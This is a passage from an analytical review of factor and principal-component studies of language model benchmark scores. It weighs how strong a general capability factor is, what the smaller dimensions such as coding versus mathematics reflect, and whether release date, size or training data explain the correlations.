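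The scale predicts scores least accurately where developers appear to have different priorities. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than its general capability predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, the Gemini models scored higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic optimises more for code and Google DeepMind more for tasks involving images. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low index score despite being very capable in its own field.

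Epoch AI found that correlations between the index and individual benchmarks ranged from 0.46 to 0.96, with a median of 0.90. The median is high partly because each benchmark contributes to the index it is compared with.

| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Method | Share of the first factor or component | Number of factors kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Bifactor model | 65.6% | 2 (parallel analysis suggested 1) |
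| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | Principal axis factoring | 75% | 1 |
| Holm and colleagues | 54 or 83 (the paper gives both) | 8 | Principal components and factor analysis | 75% (component), 95% (factor) | 1 |
| Berriche and colleagues | 10 | 23 tasks | Principal components, apparently with models as the variables | 95% (not comparable) | 1 |
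| Epoch AI | At least 5 per pair of benchmarks | 15 | Rank correlations | About 75%, implied by the median correlation | Not estimated |
| Ho and colleagues | 179 | 38 | Logistic score model | Average R² of 0.71 to 0.81 on benchmarks with many scores | 1, by assumption |

### Why the shares differ

Some of the differences in the table arise because the studies define the general factor's share of the variance differently. Ilić and Gignac report 65.6% from a bifactor model, but a principal component analysis of the same correlations would have given at least 75%. The bifactor model assigns any variance that the knowledge and reading tests have in common beyond the general factor to a second factor, whereas the first principal component includes part of it.

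The Danish results differ in the opposite direction. Holm and colleagues report 75% for the first principal component and 95% for a single factor. No single dimension can explain more of the total variance than the first principal component does, so if both figures come from the same scores, the 95% must be a percentage of a smaller amount, most likely the variance that the eight tasks share.

The choice of benchmarks also affects the results. Three of Ilić and Gignac's tests were sets of MMLU knowledge questions, and their scores correlated with one another at 0.98 or 0.99. Counting them as three tests gives that kind of knowledge three times the weight. Ho and colleagues describe the same weakness in their own method, where splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence. When they refitted their model 100 times on random selections of benchmarks, the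 estimated pace of progress was mostly between 0.43 and 0.64 capability units a year, compared with 0.55 for the full set.

A more varied set of tests would probably lower the share of variation that one general factor explains. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* also tested models on visual puzzles that involve completing a pattern of shapes. Scores on these puzzles correlated at only 0.09 with the models' average score on standard benchmarks. This figure comes from at most ten models, so the true correlation could be much higher or lower, but a table of scores that included many such puzzles might have a much weaker general factor.

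The number of benchmarks has a smaller effect on the first component's share of the variance. If all the correlations between benchmarks are 0.5, that share is 62.5% with four benchmarks, 54% with twelve and 51% with 38. A short list of benchmarks therefore makes the general factor look a little stronger than the correlations justify.

Scores on longer tests contain less random error, so they correlate more strongly with each other. Ilić and Gignac say this is one reason the general factor they found in language models was stronger than the one in people, which typically accounts for 40% to 50% of the variance. The median reliability of their tests was 0.97, where 1 means no random error, compared with an average of 0.88 reported for a standard human intelligence test. When they kept only the six tests with the fewest questions, the average correlation fell from 0.73 to 0.63. This is still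 higher than the 0.45 to 0.50 usual in people, so test length can't fully explain the difference.

Faulty test conditions can raise or lower the share of variation that the general factor explains. Berriche and colleagues found that Gemma-4, a model from Google, scored 4% on CyberMetric because it copied a placeholder from the instructions instead of answering. It scored 95% once the problem was fixed. A fault that affects only one benchmark lowers the share by weakening that benchmark's correlations with the others. But if a model struggles with answer formats on every benchmark, its scores will be low across all of them, which strengthens the correlations and raises the share. Gemma-4 rose in the rankings on all eight benchmarks once the test conditions were standardised. The Danish study may contain a similar effect, since it included models not trained to follow instructions, and these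 generally did poorly.

The effect of missing scores depends on which ones are missing. They raise the correlation between two benchmarks if the few models the benchmarks have in common were released years apart. They may have the opposite effect for Fiction.liveBench, a test of understanding long stories. According to Epoch AI, it covers only models released since December 2024, so other benchmarks may rank some of them differently.

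The general factor's share of the variance may depend most on how widely the models differ in general capability. Suppose that these differences contribute a variance of 3 to each benchmark, and that specific skills and errors contribute 1. The general factor's share is then 3/4, or 75%. A second group of models, tested on the same benchmarks, might be only half as spread out in general capability but vary just as much in specific skills and errors. Halving the spread divides the general variance by four, to 0.75, so the share falls to 0.75/1.75, or 43%. Doubling the original spread would raise the share to 92%.

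Model size is one source of this spread. The number of parameters, the usual measure of size, correlated at 0.54 with the general factor in the sample of 591 models. Release date is another source. On the capability scale of Ho and colleagues, GPT-5 is 1.25 units above Claude 2.0, released two years earlier, while the ten best models at the time of their analysis were all within about 0.2 units of one another. A share of 75% from a table covering several years is therefore weak evidence of how well one number describes the differences among the leading models of a single year, because those models differ much less in general capability but may differ as much as ever in their specific strengths.

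## What the smaller dimensions measure

If a general factor explains two-thirds to three-quarters of the variation in benchmark scores, a quarter to a third is left over. Some of that is measurement error. If the rest reflects lasting differences between skills, similar dimensions should reappear when researchers test other models on other benchmarks. A dimension that appears only once may come from a few unusual models.

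### Comprehension, language modelling and reasoning

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to identify these dimensions. It used published scores for 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a large collection of language model tests. The models date from 2020 to early 2023, and 21 of them come from three developers (OpenAI, Cohere and AI21).

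Burnell and colleagues used the Hull method, which suggested three factors. The first loaded highly on comprehension tasks, such as summarising news articles and answering questions about a passage. The second covered language modelling, the ability to predict how a text continues, which is close to what pretraining loss measures. The third loaded highly on mathematics problems and pattern-finding puzzles, so they called it reasoning.

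The three factors explained 82% of the variance, but this is compatible with a strong general factor. The oblimin rotation allowed the factors to correlate, and comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, so a single component would have explained at least 58% of the variance. The other two dimensions therefore add at most about 24 percentage points.

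The three-factor model fit the correlations poorly, with a CFI of 0.70 and an RMSEA of 0.26, both well outside the conventional limits. Burnell and colleagues attributed this to the small sample and repeated the analysis with a Bayesian method, which works better with few models and estimates the number of factors from the data. It also found three factors, with largely the same tasks in each. The result therefore doesn't depend on one estimation method, though both analyses used the same 29 models and it could still depend on that sample.

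The two largest InstructGPT models, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, account for 78% of the variation in scores on the reasoning factor. They scored 3.58 and 3.11, while the next best model scored 1.04 and all the others scored below 0.7. Any two tasks on which these two models did unusually well will correlate, whatever skills the tasks require. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, correlated at 0.89 with a test of recognising toxic comments, but only at 0.50 with HellaSwag, a test of common sense.

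The name "reasoning" is also doubtful. The two tasks with the highest loadings were TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and BBQ, which tests for social bias. Burnell and colleagues suggest that a model has to reason to avoid the tempting wrong answers on these tasks. But two tasks designed to test deductive reasoning had loadings of only 0.40 and 0.28. The factor may partly describe what the largest InstructGPT models happened to be good at.

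Instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow instructions, correlated at −0.50 with language modelling and 0.44 with reasoning. Model size, by contrast, correlated positively with all three factors. Burnell and colleagues concluded that a change that improves one ability might impair another. Their factor scores show, however, that the losses and the gains occurred in different models:

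| Model size | Language modelling, GPT-3 | Language modelling, InstructGPT | Reasoning, GPT-3 | Reasoning, InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada (2.7 billion parameters) | −0.51 | −4.00 | −0.57 | −0.54 |
| Babbage (6.7 billion) | −0.14 | −1.65 | −0.57 | −0.58 |
| Curie (13 billion) | 0.10 | −0.99 | −0.44 | −0.49 |
| Davinci (175 billion) | 0.13 | 0.45 and 0.47 (two versions) | −0.02 | 3.11 and 3.58 |

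The three smaller InstructGPT models were worse at language modelling than the GPT-3 models of the same size, and no better at reasoning. The largest InstructGPT models were far better at reasoning and slightly better at language modelling. The models compared are the same size but may differ in more than instruction tuning.

Both correlations depend heavily on a few models. Without the two smallest InstructGPT models, the correlation between instruction tuning and language modelling is about −0.3. Without the two largest, the correlation with reasoning is about 0.2. With 27 models, neither is clearly different from zero. The study is weak evidence of a general trade-off, but it does show that a training method can affect some skills much more than others.

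### Mathematics and programming in base models

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) wanted to relate capabilities to training compute. They first extracted principal components from the scores of 77 models in 21 families on eight benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag, GSM8K and HumanEval, which tests whether a model can write short programs. Their main analysis excluded instruction tuning by using only base models, which have been through pretraining but not the later stages.

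The first component explained nearly 80% of the variance and the first three about 97%, so the second and third together added about 17 percentage points. Ruan and colleagues interpreted the three as general, reasoning and programming capability.

The second component gives the most weight to mathematics and programming. Because the first component is a weighted average of all the benchmarks, every later one must have some negative weights. A high score on the second component therefore means that a model is better at mathematics and programming than its other benchmark scores would suggest, and the model may still reason poorly in absolute terms.

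The third component mainly reflects programming, possibly because four of the 21 model families in the sample were trained specifically on code. StarCoder 15.5B, from one of these families, scored 34% on HumanEval and 47% on HellaSwag, while LLaMA 65B, a general-purpose model, scored 23% and 86%.

The analysis also gave more influence to benchmarks whose scores varied more. Ruan and colleagues did not rescale the benchmarks to have equal variance, because most scores were already between 0 and 1. But HellaSwag scores ranged from 27% to 89%, and TruthfulQA scores only from 32% to 60%. A dimension specific to truthfulness would have added little to the total variance, so the 97% figure is weak evidence that no such dimension exists.

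The pattern was similar in a separate set of instruction-tuned models that included GPT-4 and Claude 2, where three components explained 98.6% of the variance. Ruan and colleagues also tried non-negative matrix factorisation, which doesn't allow negative weights. Its components included one for reasoning and one for language understanding. The same scores can therefore produce differently named dimensions, even though a few dimensions are enough to summarise the scores.

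### A component that separates Claude models from OpenAI models

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) covers newer models and harder benchmarks. It uses the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, but only benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component has positive weights and captures about half the variance. This is less than in most of the older tables, possibly because the models differ less in general capability or the benchmarks test more varied skills.

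In a parallel analysis, the second component was borderline and the rest were consistent with noise. Seven benchmarks account for over 80% of the second component's weight, measured by the squares of the weights:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work in a simulated company | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Using a computer desktop | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Using a computer desktop | 0.35 |
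| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Predicting from a picture where a ball will fall | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Answering questions about videos | −0.35 |

The benchmarks with positive weights on this component are agentic, meaning the model has to carry out a task over many steps, and those with negative weights test vision or advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all Claude models, from the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, so Epoch AI calls the component "Claudiness". But the five lowest-scoring models were all from OpenAI, so it could equally be named after that company.

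Epoch AI thinks the component matches Anthropic's known emphasis on agentic coding and takes this as weak evidence that developers have to work on different skills separately. It doesn't claim the component is statistically secure.

The borderline component may well be real, because parallel analysis tends to miss small dimensions. But Epoch AI filled in missing scores using the five most similar models, which are often from the same developer, and this could have created or exaggerated a difference between developers. For example, if one Claude model did well on an agentic benchmark and similar Claude models had no score there, its result would raise their filled-in scores.

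A different method, which doesn't fill in missing scores, gives some support for such a difference. The one-capability model of Ho and colleagues predicted too low a score for a Claude model on SWE-bench Verified and too high a score for several Claude models on GeoBench, which uses photographs. The errors were reversed for Gemini models.

Like the second component, these misfits show that Claude models are relatively weak at vision. But they involve Gemini models rather than OpenAI models, and SWE-bench Verified is not among the seven benchmarks with large weights on the component. The two analyses also use overlapping data from Epoch AI, so neither independently confirms the other.

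### Software engineering and mathematics in 2026

Epoch AI's domain-specific indices allow a more direct comparison of coding with mathematics. A model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 performs as well on mathematics benchmarks as a typical model with a general index of 160. The 5-point difference measures how much stronger the model is at mathematics than is typical for its general index.

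Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compares Claude models' software engineering and mathematics indices with their general index, using models that have at least two benchmark scores in each domain. In most generations, the software engineering index was above the general index. The mathematics index was usually below it, but this gap may be closing, since the two were within one point of each other for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Recent models kept their advantage in software engineering.

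Barry and Lee (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra four points above its general index in mathematics and two points below it in software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1, by contrast, was three points above its general index in software engineering.

A rough conversion into time shows how large these differences are. GPT-5 was 0.68 to 0.84 units above Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the scale of Ho and colleagues, depending on the version of Sonnet, and 20 points above it on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The rate of progress they report, 0.55 units a year, is therefore about 13 to 16 index points a year. At that rate, a three-point advantage equals two or three months of progress.

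Differences this small are sensitive to changes in the index. Barry and Lee gave Fable 5.1 a general score of 164 in September 2026. By October it had 166 (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch AI fits all models and benchmarks together, so a model's score can change when new results arrive for other models. If only the general score had changed, Fable 5.1's three-point advantage in software engineering would have shrunk to one point, but the software engineering score may have changed too. A domain index can also be based on as few as two benchmarks. A pattern across several generations of Claude is therefore better evidence than the profile of a single model.

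Fable 5.1 also scores higher than GPT-6 Astra on another organisation's coding tests, but its results there don't show that coding is its particular strength. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives Fable 5.1 a score of 70 and GPT-6 Astra 67 on an index of coding agents. Fable 5.1 also leads on Artificial Analysis' general index, by 66 to 61, whereas GPT-6 Astra led on Epoch AI's general index in September. Whether Fable 5.1 looks like a coding specialist therefore depends on which benchmarks the general index includes. Part of the three-point gap in coding may also come from software, because Artificial Analysis ran each model in its developer's own tool, Claude Code for Fable 5.1 and Codex for GPT-6 Astra.

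The pattern may have continued with the next pair of models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, describes these two as the top models on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, tested models on 206 professional tasks in 11 fields, including law, chip design and software engineering. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly in software engineering. The benchmark is new and has few tasks per field, but it supports the pattern with results from outside Epoch AI's data.

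### Why mathematics and coding change sides

| Study | Smaller dimensions | Where mathematics and coding fall |
|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | Comprehension, language modelling, reasoning | Mathematics on the reasoning factor, no coding tasks |
| Ilić and Gignac | Knowledge and reading | Mathematics outside the second factor, no coding tests |
| Ruan and colleagues | Mathematics with programming, then programming | Together on the second component, programming mostly alone on the third |
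| Epoch AI (component analysis) | Agentic tasks against vision and advanced mathematics | Mathematics opposite agentic tasks, no ordinary coding benchmark among the large weights |
| Epoch AI (domain-specific indices) | Mathematics and software engineering, chosen in advance | On opposite sides of the general index for GPT-6 Astra and most earlier Claude models |

The dimension that recurs most clearly appears in the older studies and separates knowledge and comprehension from mathematics and reasoning. Burnell and colleagues separated comprehension from reasoning, with HellaSwag in the first group and GSM8K in the second. Ilić and Gignac found a factor for knowledge and reading that left out mathematics. Ruan and colleagues found a distinction between mathematics and programming and the other benchmarks, which mostly test knowledge and common sense. All three results suggest that older models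 could be good at understanding text without being equally good at multi-step problems. The results are not fully independent, since Ilić and Gignac took scores from Hugging Face's leaderboard of open models, as did Ruan and colleagues.

Epoch AI's component analysis could not have found the same contrast on the same tests, because its 2023 cut-off excludes all eight benchmarks that Ruan and colleagues used. Burnell and colleagues' language modelling factor could not have reappeared either, because the newer benchmarks do not measure how well a model predicts text. If a later study does not find a dimension, that is therefore weak evidence that the dimension has disappeared.

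Rotation explains part of the disagreement between Burnell and colleagues, who used correlated factors, and the two component analyses, which used unrotated principal components. It can't directly explain why the two component analyses differ from each other. But principal components are ordered by variance, which can similarly change what the smaller dimensions appear to measure.

Suppose that, after accounting for the general component, the models still differ by equal amounts in mathematics and coding. If models that are relatively good at one tend to be relatively good at the other, the sum of the two skills varies more than the difference, so the second component puts mathematics and coding on the same side and a later component contrasts them. If models that are relatively good at one tend to be relatively poor at the other, the difference varies more, so the second component puts them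 on opposite sides. The same two dimensions exist in either case, but their order changes.

The older base models fit the first case. OPT-66B, a model from Meta, scored 76% on HellaSwag but only 1% on HumanEval. Qwen1.5-7B, a later and much smaller model from Alibaba, scored 79% and 35%. Many of the weaker models also scored too low on GSM8K for their scores to distinguish them. The main remaining difference was whether a model could do mathematics and programming at all. Today's leading models can do both, so more of the remaining difference between them comes from their developers' particular strengths.

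The tests have also changed. Mathematics benchmarks have moved from school problems (GSM8K) to research-level ones (FrontierMath Tier 4), and coding benchmarks have moved from writing short programs (HumanEval) to software engineering tasks that may involve finding and fixing a fault in a large codebase. School mathematics and short programs may depend on much the same ability, even if research mathematics and software engineering do not.

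The published tables cannot fully separate the effect of the models from the effect of the benchmarks, because older models would score close to zero on the new benchmarks and newer models would score close to 100% on many of the old ones. The models probably still account for much of the change, because GPT-6 Astra and most earlier Claude models have opposite profiles on the same kinds of benchmark. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 nearly closed the gap in mathematics, so a model can do well on modern benchmarks in both mathematics and software engineering.

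### A skill or a developer's priorities

A dimension can reflect both a skill and a developer's priorities. If Anthropic can make a model unusually good at software engineering without making it equally good at mathematics, the two skills must be at least partly separate. But if every developer had put the same effort into both, the scores might have shown only a general factor, even though the skills were just as separate.

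But a comparison between two developers is weak evidence of which skills belong together. Vision and advanced mathematics have the same sign on Epoch AI's second component. They might share some ability, or OpenAI's models might have been better than Claude at both for unrelated reasons. Any difference between the two companies' models would tend to show up on the same component. Having many models from each company doesn't solve this, because models from one developer share much of their training data and methods.

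Differences among models from the same developer are more informative. Claude's weakness in mathematics shrank, but according to Epoch AI, its advantage in software engineering remained. If a single dimension ran from software engineering at one end to mathematics at the other, both should have shrunk. This suggests that the two can change independently, although the changes are only a few points and the evidence comes from one developer. A stronger test would subtract each developer's average from its models' scores and check which benchmarks still rise and fall together. Some variation should remain after the subtraction because, as Ho and colleagues note, a developer may also optimise different models for different things.

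The present evidence suggests that the contrast in older models between understanding text and solving multi-step problems is more likely to reflect a difference between skills than the contrast in newer models between agentic tasks and mathematics. The newer contrast is better described as a difference in the strengths of each developer's models, which the next generation could reverse.

Developers' profiles can also affect measurements of progress. Suppose an older model has a software engineering index of 160. Progress since that model is four points if the state of the art is GPT-6 Astra, at 164, and seven points if it is Claude Fable 5.1, at 167. Both models were available in September 2026, so the difference comes from the choice of developer rather than the passage of time.

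## Why a general factor appears

Two skills that have nothing to do with each other can correlate strongly if both improve over time. Suppose that each skill is the sum of a common time trend T and variation of its own, which is independent of the other skill's and has a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between the two skills is then

r = var(T) / (var(T) + 1)

In a table covering many years, the trend might have a standard deviation of 3. Its variance is then 9, so the skills correlate at 9/(9 + 1), or 0.9. Among models from a single period, the trend's standard deviation might be only 0.5. Its variance is then 0.25, and the correlation is 0.25/(0.25 + 1), or 0.2. With ten such skills, the first principal component would explain 91% of the variance across many years and 28% within a single period, although the skills are unrelated apart from the trend in both cases.

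A strong general factor could have several causes. Models may have one underlying ability that affects every score. Larger or newer models may be better at everything. Models may have learned from much the same text, or their developers may have worked on every skill at once. Researchers can test some of these explanations by controlling for model size or release date and checking how much correlation between scores remains.

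### Release date

Krakauer removed the time trend from scores on five benchmarks (MMLU, GSM8K, MATH, HumanEval and GPQA Diamond), using the 19 models with scores on all of them. He fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores against release date and kept only how far each model scored above or below it. Release date explained between 47% (GSM8K) and 72% (GPQA Diamond) of the variance in scores. All ten correlations between the benchmarks remained positive, with an average of 0.71, and the first component still explained 77% of the variance, compared with 90% before he removed the trend. If the benchmarks had only the time trend in common, the remaining differences would have been uncorrelated.

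A common trend could still be the main cause, because release date is an imperfect measure of how advanced a model is. A developer may release its best model and a small, cheap one in the same month. Suppose release date accounts for 70% of the trend's variance in the invented example. Controlling for release date then leaves 2.7 of the trend's original variance of 9, and the two unrelated skills still correlate at 2.7/3.7, or 0.73.

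Zhu made the same kind of adjustment with 96 model configurations and twelve benchmarks. Release date explained about half of the variation in the first factor. After the adjustment, that factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the 95% interval for the fall ran from −5.3 to 32.7 percentage points, so there may have been no fall. When Zhu counted each model once, instead of once per reasoning setting, the share fell by 24.1 points.

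Parallel analysis still kept one factor after the adjustment. The percentages come from a three-factor solution in which Zhu allowed the factors to correlate, and two of the three pairs of factors still correlated at 0.67 and 0.72. A general factor can persist in such correlations even when the first factor's share falls.

Zhu also points out that adjusting for release date removes real progress, since newer models have better data and methods. If models had a single underlying ability that improved every year, the adjustment would remove part of it. The fall in the first factor's share therefore doesn't measure how much of the general factor is spurious.

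Evidence from recent models also suggests that release date does not fully explain why systems that do well on some benchmarks tend to do well on others. *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (2026) used 44 recent systems to compare ways of predicting which of two systems would score higher on a benchmark. Predictions based on the systems' scores on other benchmarks were correct for 83% of pairs. Predictions based on release date were more than 8 percentage points less accurate.

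Another approach is to compare models from the same period. Krakauer did this with four benchmarks (the same five without GPQA Diamond):

| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

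He interprets the fall from 92% to 64% as real. He thinks developers at first all built larger versions of similar models, and later began to specialise in areas such as reasoning and coding.

The samples are too small to establish this. In Krakauer's own simulations with seven models and four benchmarks, random data produce a first component above 64% one time in twenty. With only four models, this would happen more often. The 64% is therefore compatible with either no general factor or a strong one. Even the correlations from the earlier periods are very uncertain. A correlation of 0.90 between two benchmarks, calculated from eight models, has a 95% interval of about 0.53 to 0.98.

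The periods also differ in length, as the one with the 92% share lasted 13 months and the next only six. Krakauer argues that the time trend within a period is negligible, but the longer period would have a stronger trend and so higher correlations, as in the invented example. It also included models of very different ability. On a scale from 0 for the weakest of the 19 models to 100 for the strongest, Llama 2 70B Chat was at 0 and GPT-4 at 58.

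The results within periods support the existence of a general factor more strongly than its decline. With all five benchmarks and seven models in each period, the first component explained 92% of the variance in the period that began in March 2023 and 77% in the next, both well above what random data would produce. The general factor therefore can't come only from comparing old models with new ones, although the models within each period still differed in size and cost.

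Krakauer also argues that the general factor hides trade-offs between skills, such as knowledge and coding. After he removed the first component from the five-benchmark table, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were negative, and the average of all ten was −0.24. But this average is mostly a mathematical result of removing the component, so it isn't evidence that improving one skill harms another. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the first component, so what remains of each model's scores adds up to about zero. A model that is above its general level on one benchmark must then be below it on others, which forces the average correlation to about −1/4.

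### Model size

In Ilić and Gignac's sample, parameter count explains less than half of the variation in the general factor. The correlation between the two is 0.54, which corresponds to 29% of the variation, or 0.62 when they compared rankings, which corresponds to 38%. The general factor rose steeply up to about 10 billion parameters and much more slowly above 30 billion.

Kearns tested whether model size explains the correlations between benchmarks. He used the scores of 4,395 models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, whose tasks include evaluating logical formulas, detecting sarcasm and tracking objects as they move. For each subtask, he fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores against the logarithm of the parameter count, then correlated what the curves did not explain. The average correlation between subtasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

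This modest fall understates the role of size, because removing size also removes some of each subtask's own variance. If size explains a fraction s of the variance in every subtask, a correlation of r becomes

(r − s)/(1 − s)

For 0.64 to become 0.48, s must be about 0.31. This is plausible, since size explained between 12% and 52% of the variance in individual subtasks. Size would then account for roughly 0.31 of the original 0.64, or nearly half. The rest could come from a single underlying ability or from anything else that makes one model better than another of the same size, such as more training data or a later release date.

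Kearns also fitted factor models with and without size. In the models with size, the factors depend partly on the logarithm of the parameter count. The table gives each factor's share of the common variance:

| Scores | Size in the model | First factor | Second factor | Third factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | No | 72% | 16% | Small |
| Logit-transformed | No | 41% | 37% | 14% |
| Logit-transformed | Yes | 41% | 36% | 14% |

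Kearns compares the first row with the last and concludes that the dominant factor was an illusion caused by model size. But those rows differ in both the transformation and the size control. The middle row, which uses logit-transformed scores without the size control, has almost the same split as the last row, so the transformation probably accounts for most of the change that Kearns attributes to size.

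The even split doesn't show that the general factor has disappeared either. Kearns allowed the factors to correlate, and in the model that included size, all three still rose with parameter count, which explained 38%, 55% and 42% of their variation. Even if size were the only thing connecting them, the factors would correlate at about 0.4 to 0.5.

Kearns's three factors may also partly separate the subtasks by difficulty. The first covers simple tasks, such as counting objects, and scores on it start to rise in fairly small models. The third covers tasks with many steps, and scores on it are high mostly in the largest models. Small models all score close to chance on the hardest subtasks, even when they differ on the easy ones, so the hard subtasks will correlate more strongly with one another than with the easy ones, even if all the subtasks depend on the same ability.

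Size also affects some skills more than others. In *Towards Fundamental Language Models* (2025), the logarithm of model size explained 81% of the variance in factual recall but about 50% of the variance in linguistic competence. Factual recall also rose more than twice as fast with size. Part of the difference may be due to the scoring scale, because the smallest model already scored 0.57 for linguistic competence, which left less room for improvement than its 0.23 for factual recall.

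*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) found a similar difference among 15 models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. Knowledge depended mostly on model size. Reasoning models were better at logical and quantitative reasoning and, more surprisingly, at understanding what other people think and feel. Size and reasoning training therefore seem to improve different skills. If developers increase both together, the scores will still show a strong general factor.

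### Shared training data

Krakauer suggests that overlapping training text contributes to the correlations but does not test this. Correlations come from differences between models, so text that every model has learned from equally cannot produce a correlation on its own.

A general factor can appear because models are trained on different amounts of text. Web pages cover many subjects, including history, law, mathematics and programming. If two developers use the same mixture of pages and one uses ten times as much of it, that developer's model is trained on more text about every subject. It will be better at all of them, even if it learned each one from separate pages.

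If this explanation is correct, changing the mixture should weaken the correlation. StarCoder 15.5B fits this prediction, since it was trained on code and beat the much larger LLaMA 65B at programming but not at common sense. But most developers of general-purpose models want a broad mixture, so tables of scores contain few models like StarCoder that could separate the skills.

Ilić and Gignac also suggest that models' scores are more consistent than people's because models process all their training text in the same way and don't have moods or get tired. Consistency can strengthen existing correlations, but it can't create one between unrelated skills.

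### One ability or many separate efforts

Greg Burnham, who wrote Epoch AI's component analysis, describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well models do on seemingly unrelated tasks. Developers can improve only this one ability, and doing so makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, and developers do unrelated work to improve each one because their customers want models with many capabilities.

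Burnham notes that benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds. The history of AI has examples of each. AlphaGo played the board game Go better than any human but could do nothing else. Early language models learned only to predict ordinary web text, yet they outperformed specialised systems on many language tasks.

The two worlds lead to different forecasts about whether progress will stay broad. In the contingent world, developers have to spend resources on each benchmark to improve on it, so progress stays broad only while they have enough resources to keep working on everything. In the deep world, work on one skill also improves the others, so progress could remain broad even if developers concentrated on a few skills.

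Burnham thinks developers' heavy spending on specialised training data is stronger evidence for the contingent world than the profile of Claude models is. This data includes simulated tasks from particular industries that models can practise through reinforcement learning. If a single ability governed performance on every task, developers would have less reason to buy separate data for each industry. But Burnham acknowledges that developers might buy this data even if what models learn from it transfers well to other tasks.

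Burnham proposes testing models on something unusual that was not in their training data. In the deep world, scores on such a benchmark should follow general capability closely. In the contingent world, the relationship should be weaker, because no developer has worked on that skill. However, outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't be sure what is unusual for a model. Burnham also suspects that benchmarks attract more attention when the best models do badly on them. The unusual benchmarks that become well known may therefore correlate less with general capability than unusual benchmarks typically do.

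The models in such a test should also be similar in size and release date. Otherwise, scores could follow general capability even if the general factor is contingent, because larger and newer models have had more of every input.

A more direct test would be to train a single model further on one skill and measure all its other skills before and after. The other skills should also improve in the deep world, but stay the same in the contingent world.

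Reasoning models are the closest published evidence to this experiment, and their results fit neither extreme. Zhou and colleagues' finding about social understanding suggests that reasoning training helps beyond mathematics and logic, but Ho and Berg found almost no benefit on GeoBench, which tests whether models can identify where a photograph was taken. Together, these findings suggest that some training transfers widely, but not to every skill. However, both come from comparing finished models that may differ in other ways, and OpenAI does not publish which tasks it used for reasoning training.

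### Rival explanations from research on human intelligence

Psychologists have proposed several ways for a general factor to appear in people without a general ability. In Thomson's sampling theory, tests correlate because they draw on some of the same small abilities. Suppose there are N independent abilities, each with a variance of 1, and each test score is the sum of a random fraction p of them. The variance of the score is pN. Two tests have p²N abilities in common on average, which is their covariance. The correlation between them is therefore

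r = p²N / pN = p

If each test draws on 73% of the abilities, the average correlation will be about 0.73, the same as in Ilić and Gignac's data. Such overlap is plausible for language models because nearly every benchmark requires a model to understand the question, follow the instructions and keep track of what it has already worked out.

In 2006, Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed a different explanation, called mutualism, in which abilities start out independent but help one another develop. For instance, a child with a larger vocabulary learns more from reading, which in turn improves vocabulary. In a language model, learning to program might help with mathematics, and vice versa.

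These theories differ on what happens when a developer improves one ability. If there is a single general ability, improving it raises every score. In Thomson's theory, improving one small ability raises scores only on the tests that use it. In mutualism, improving one ability also improves others as training continues.

Scores from finished models can't distinguish between these possibilities, because all of them predict positive correlations, but scores from many models at successive stages of training might. Mutualism predicts that the correlations will be weak at first and grow stronger as the abilities help one another. In Thomson's theory, the correlations should be present from the start, because they depend only on which abilities the tests share.

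### How factors depend on the sample

Zhou and colleagues' more basic objection to factor analysis is that the factors depend strongly on which models and benchmarks are included. The ADeLe Team, the group behind their work, explains that factor analysis succeeded with people because the structure of human abilities is stable over time and psychologists spent decades developing tests that cover it broadly. Neither condition holds for AI, where new models keep replacing old ones and the benchmarks cover only some of what models can do.

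An ability that every model in the sample has, or that every model lacks, produces no differences in scores and so can't appear as a factor. If no model can do research-level mathematics, even ten benchmarks of it will not produce a factor. When a few models learn to do it, a new factor may appear, even though the relationship between that skill and the others has not changed.

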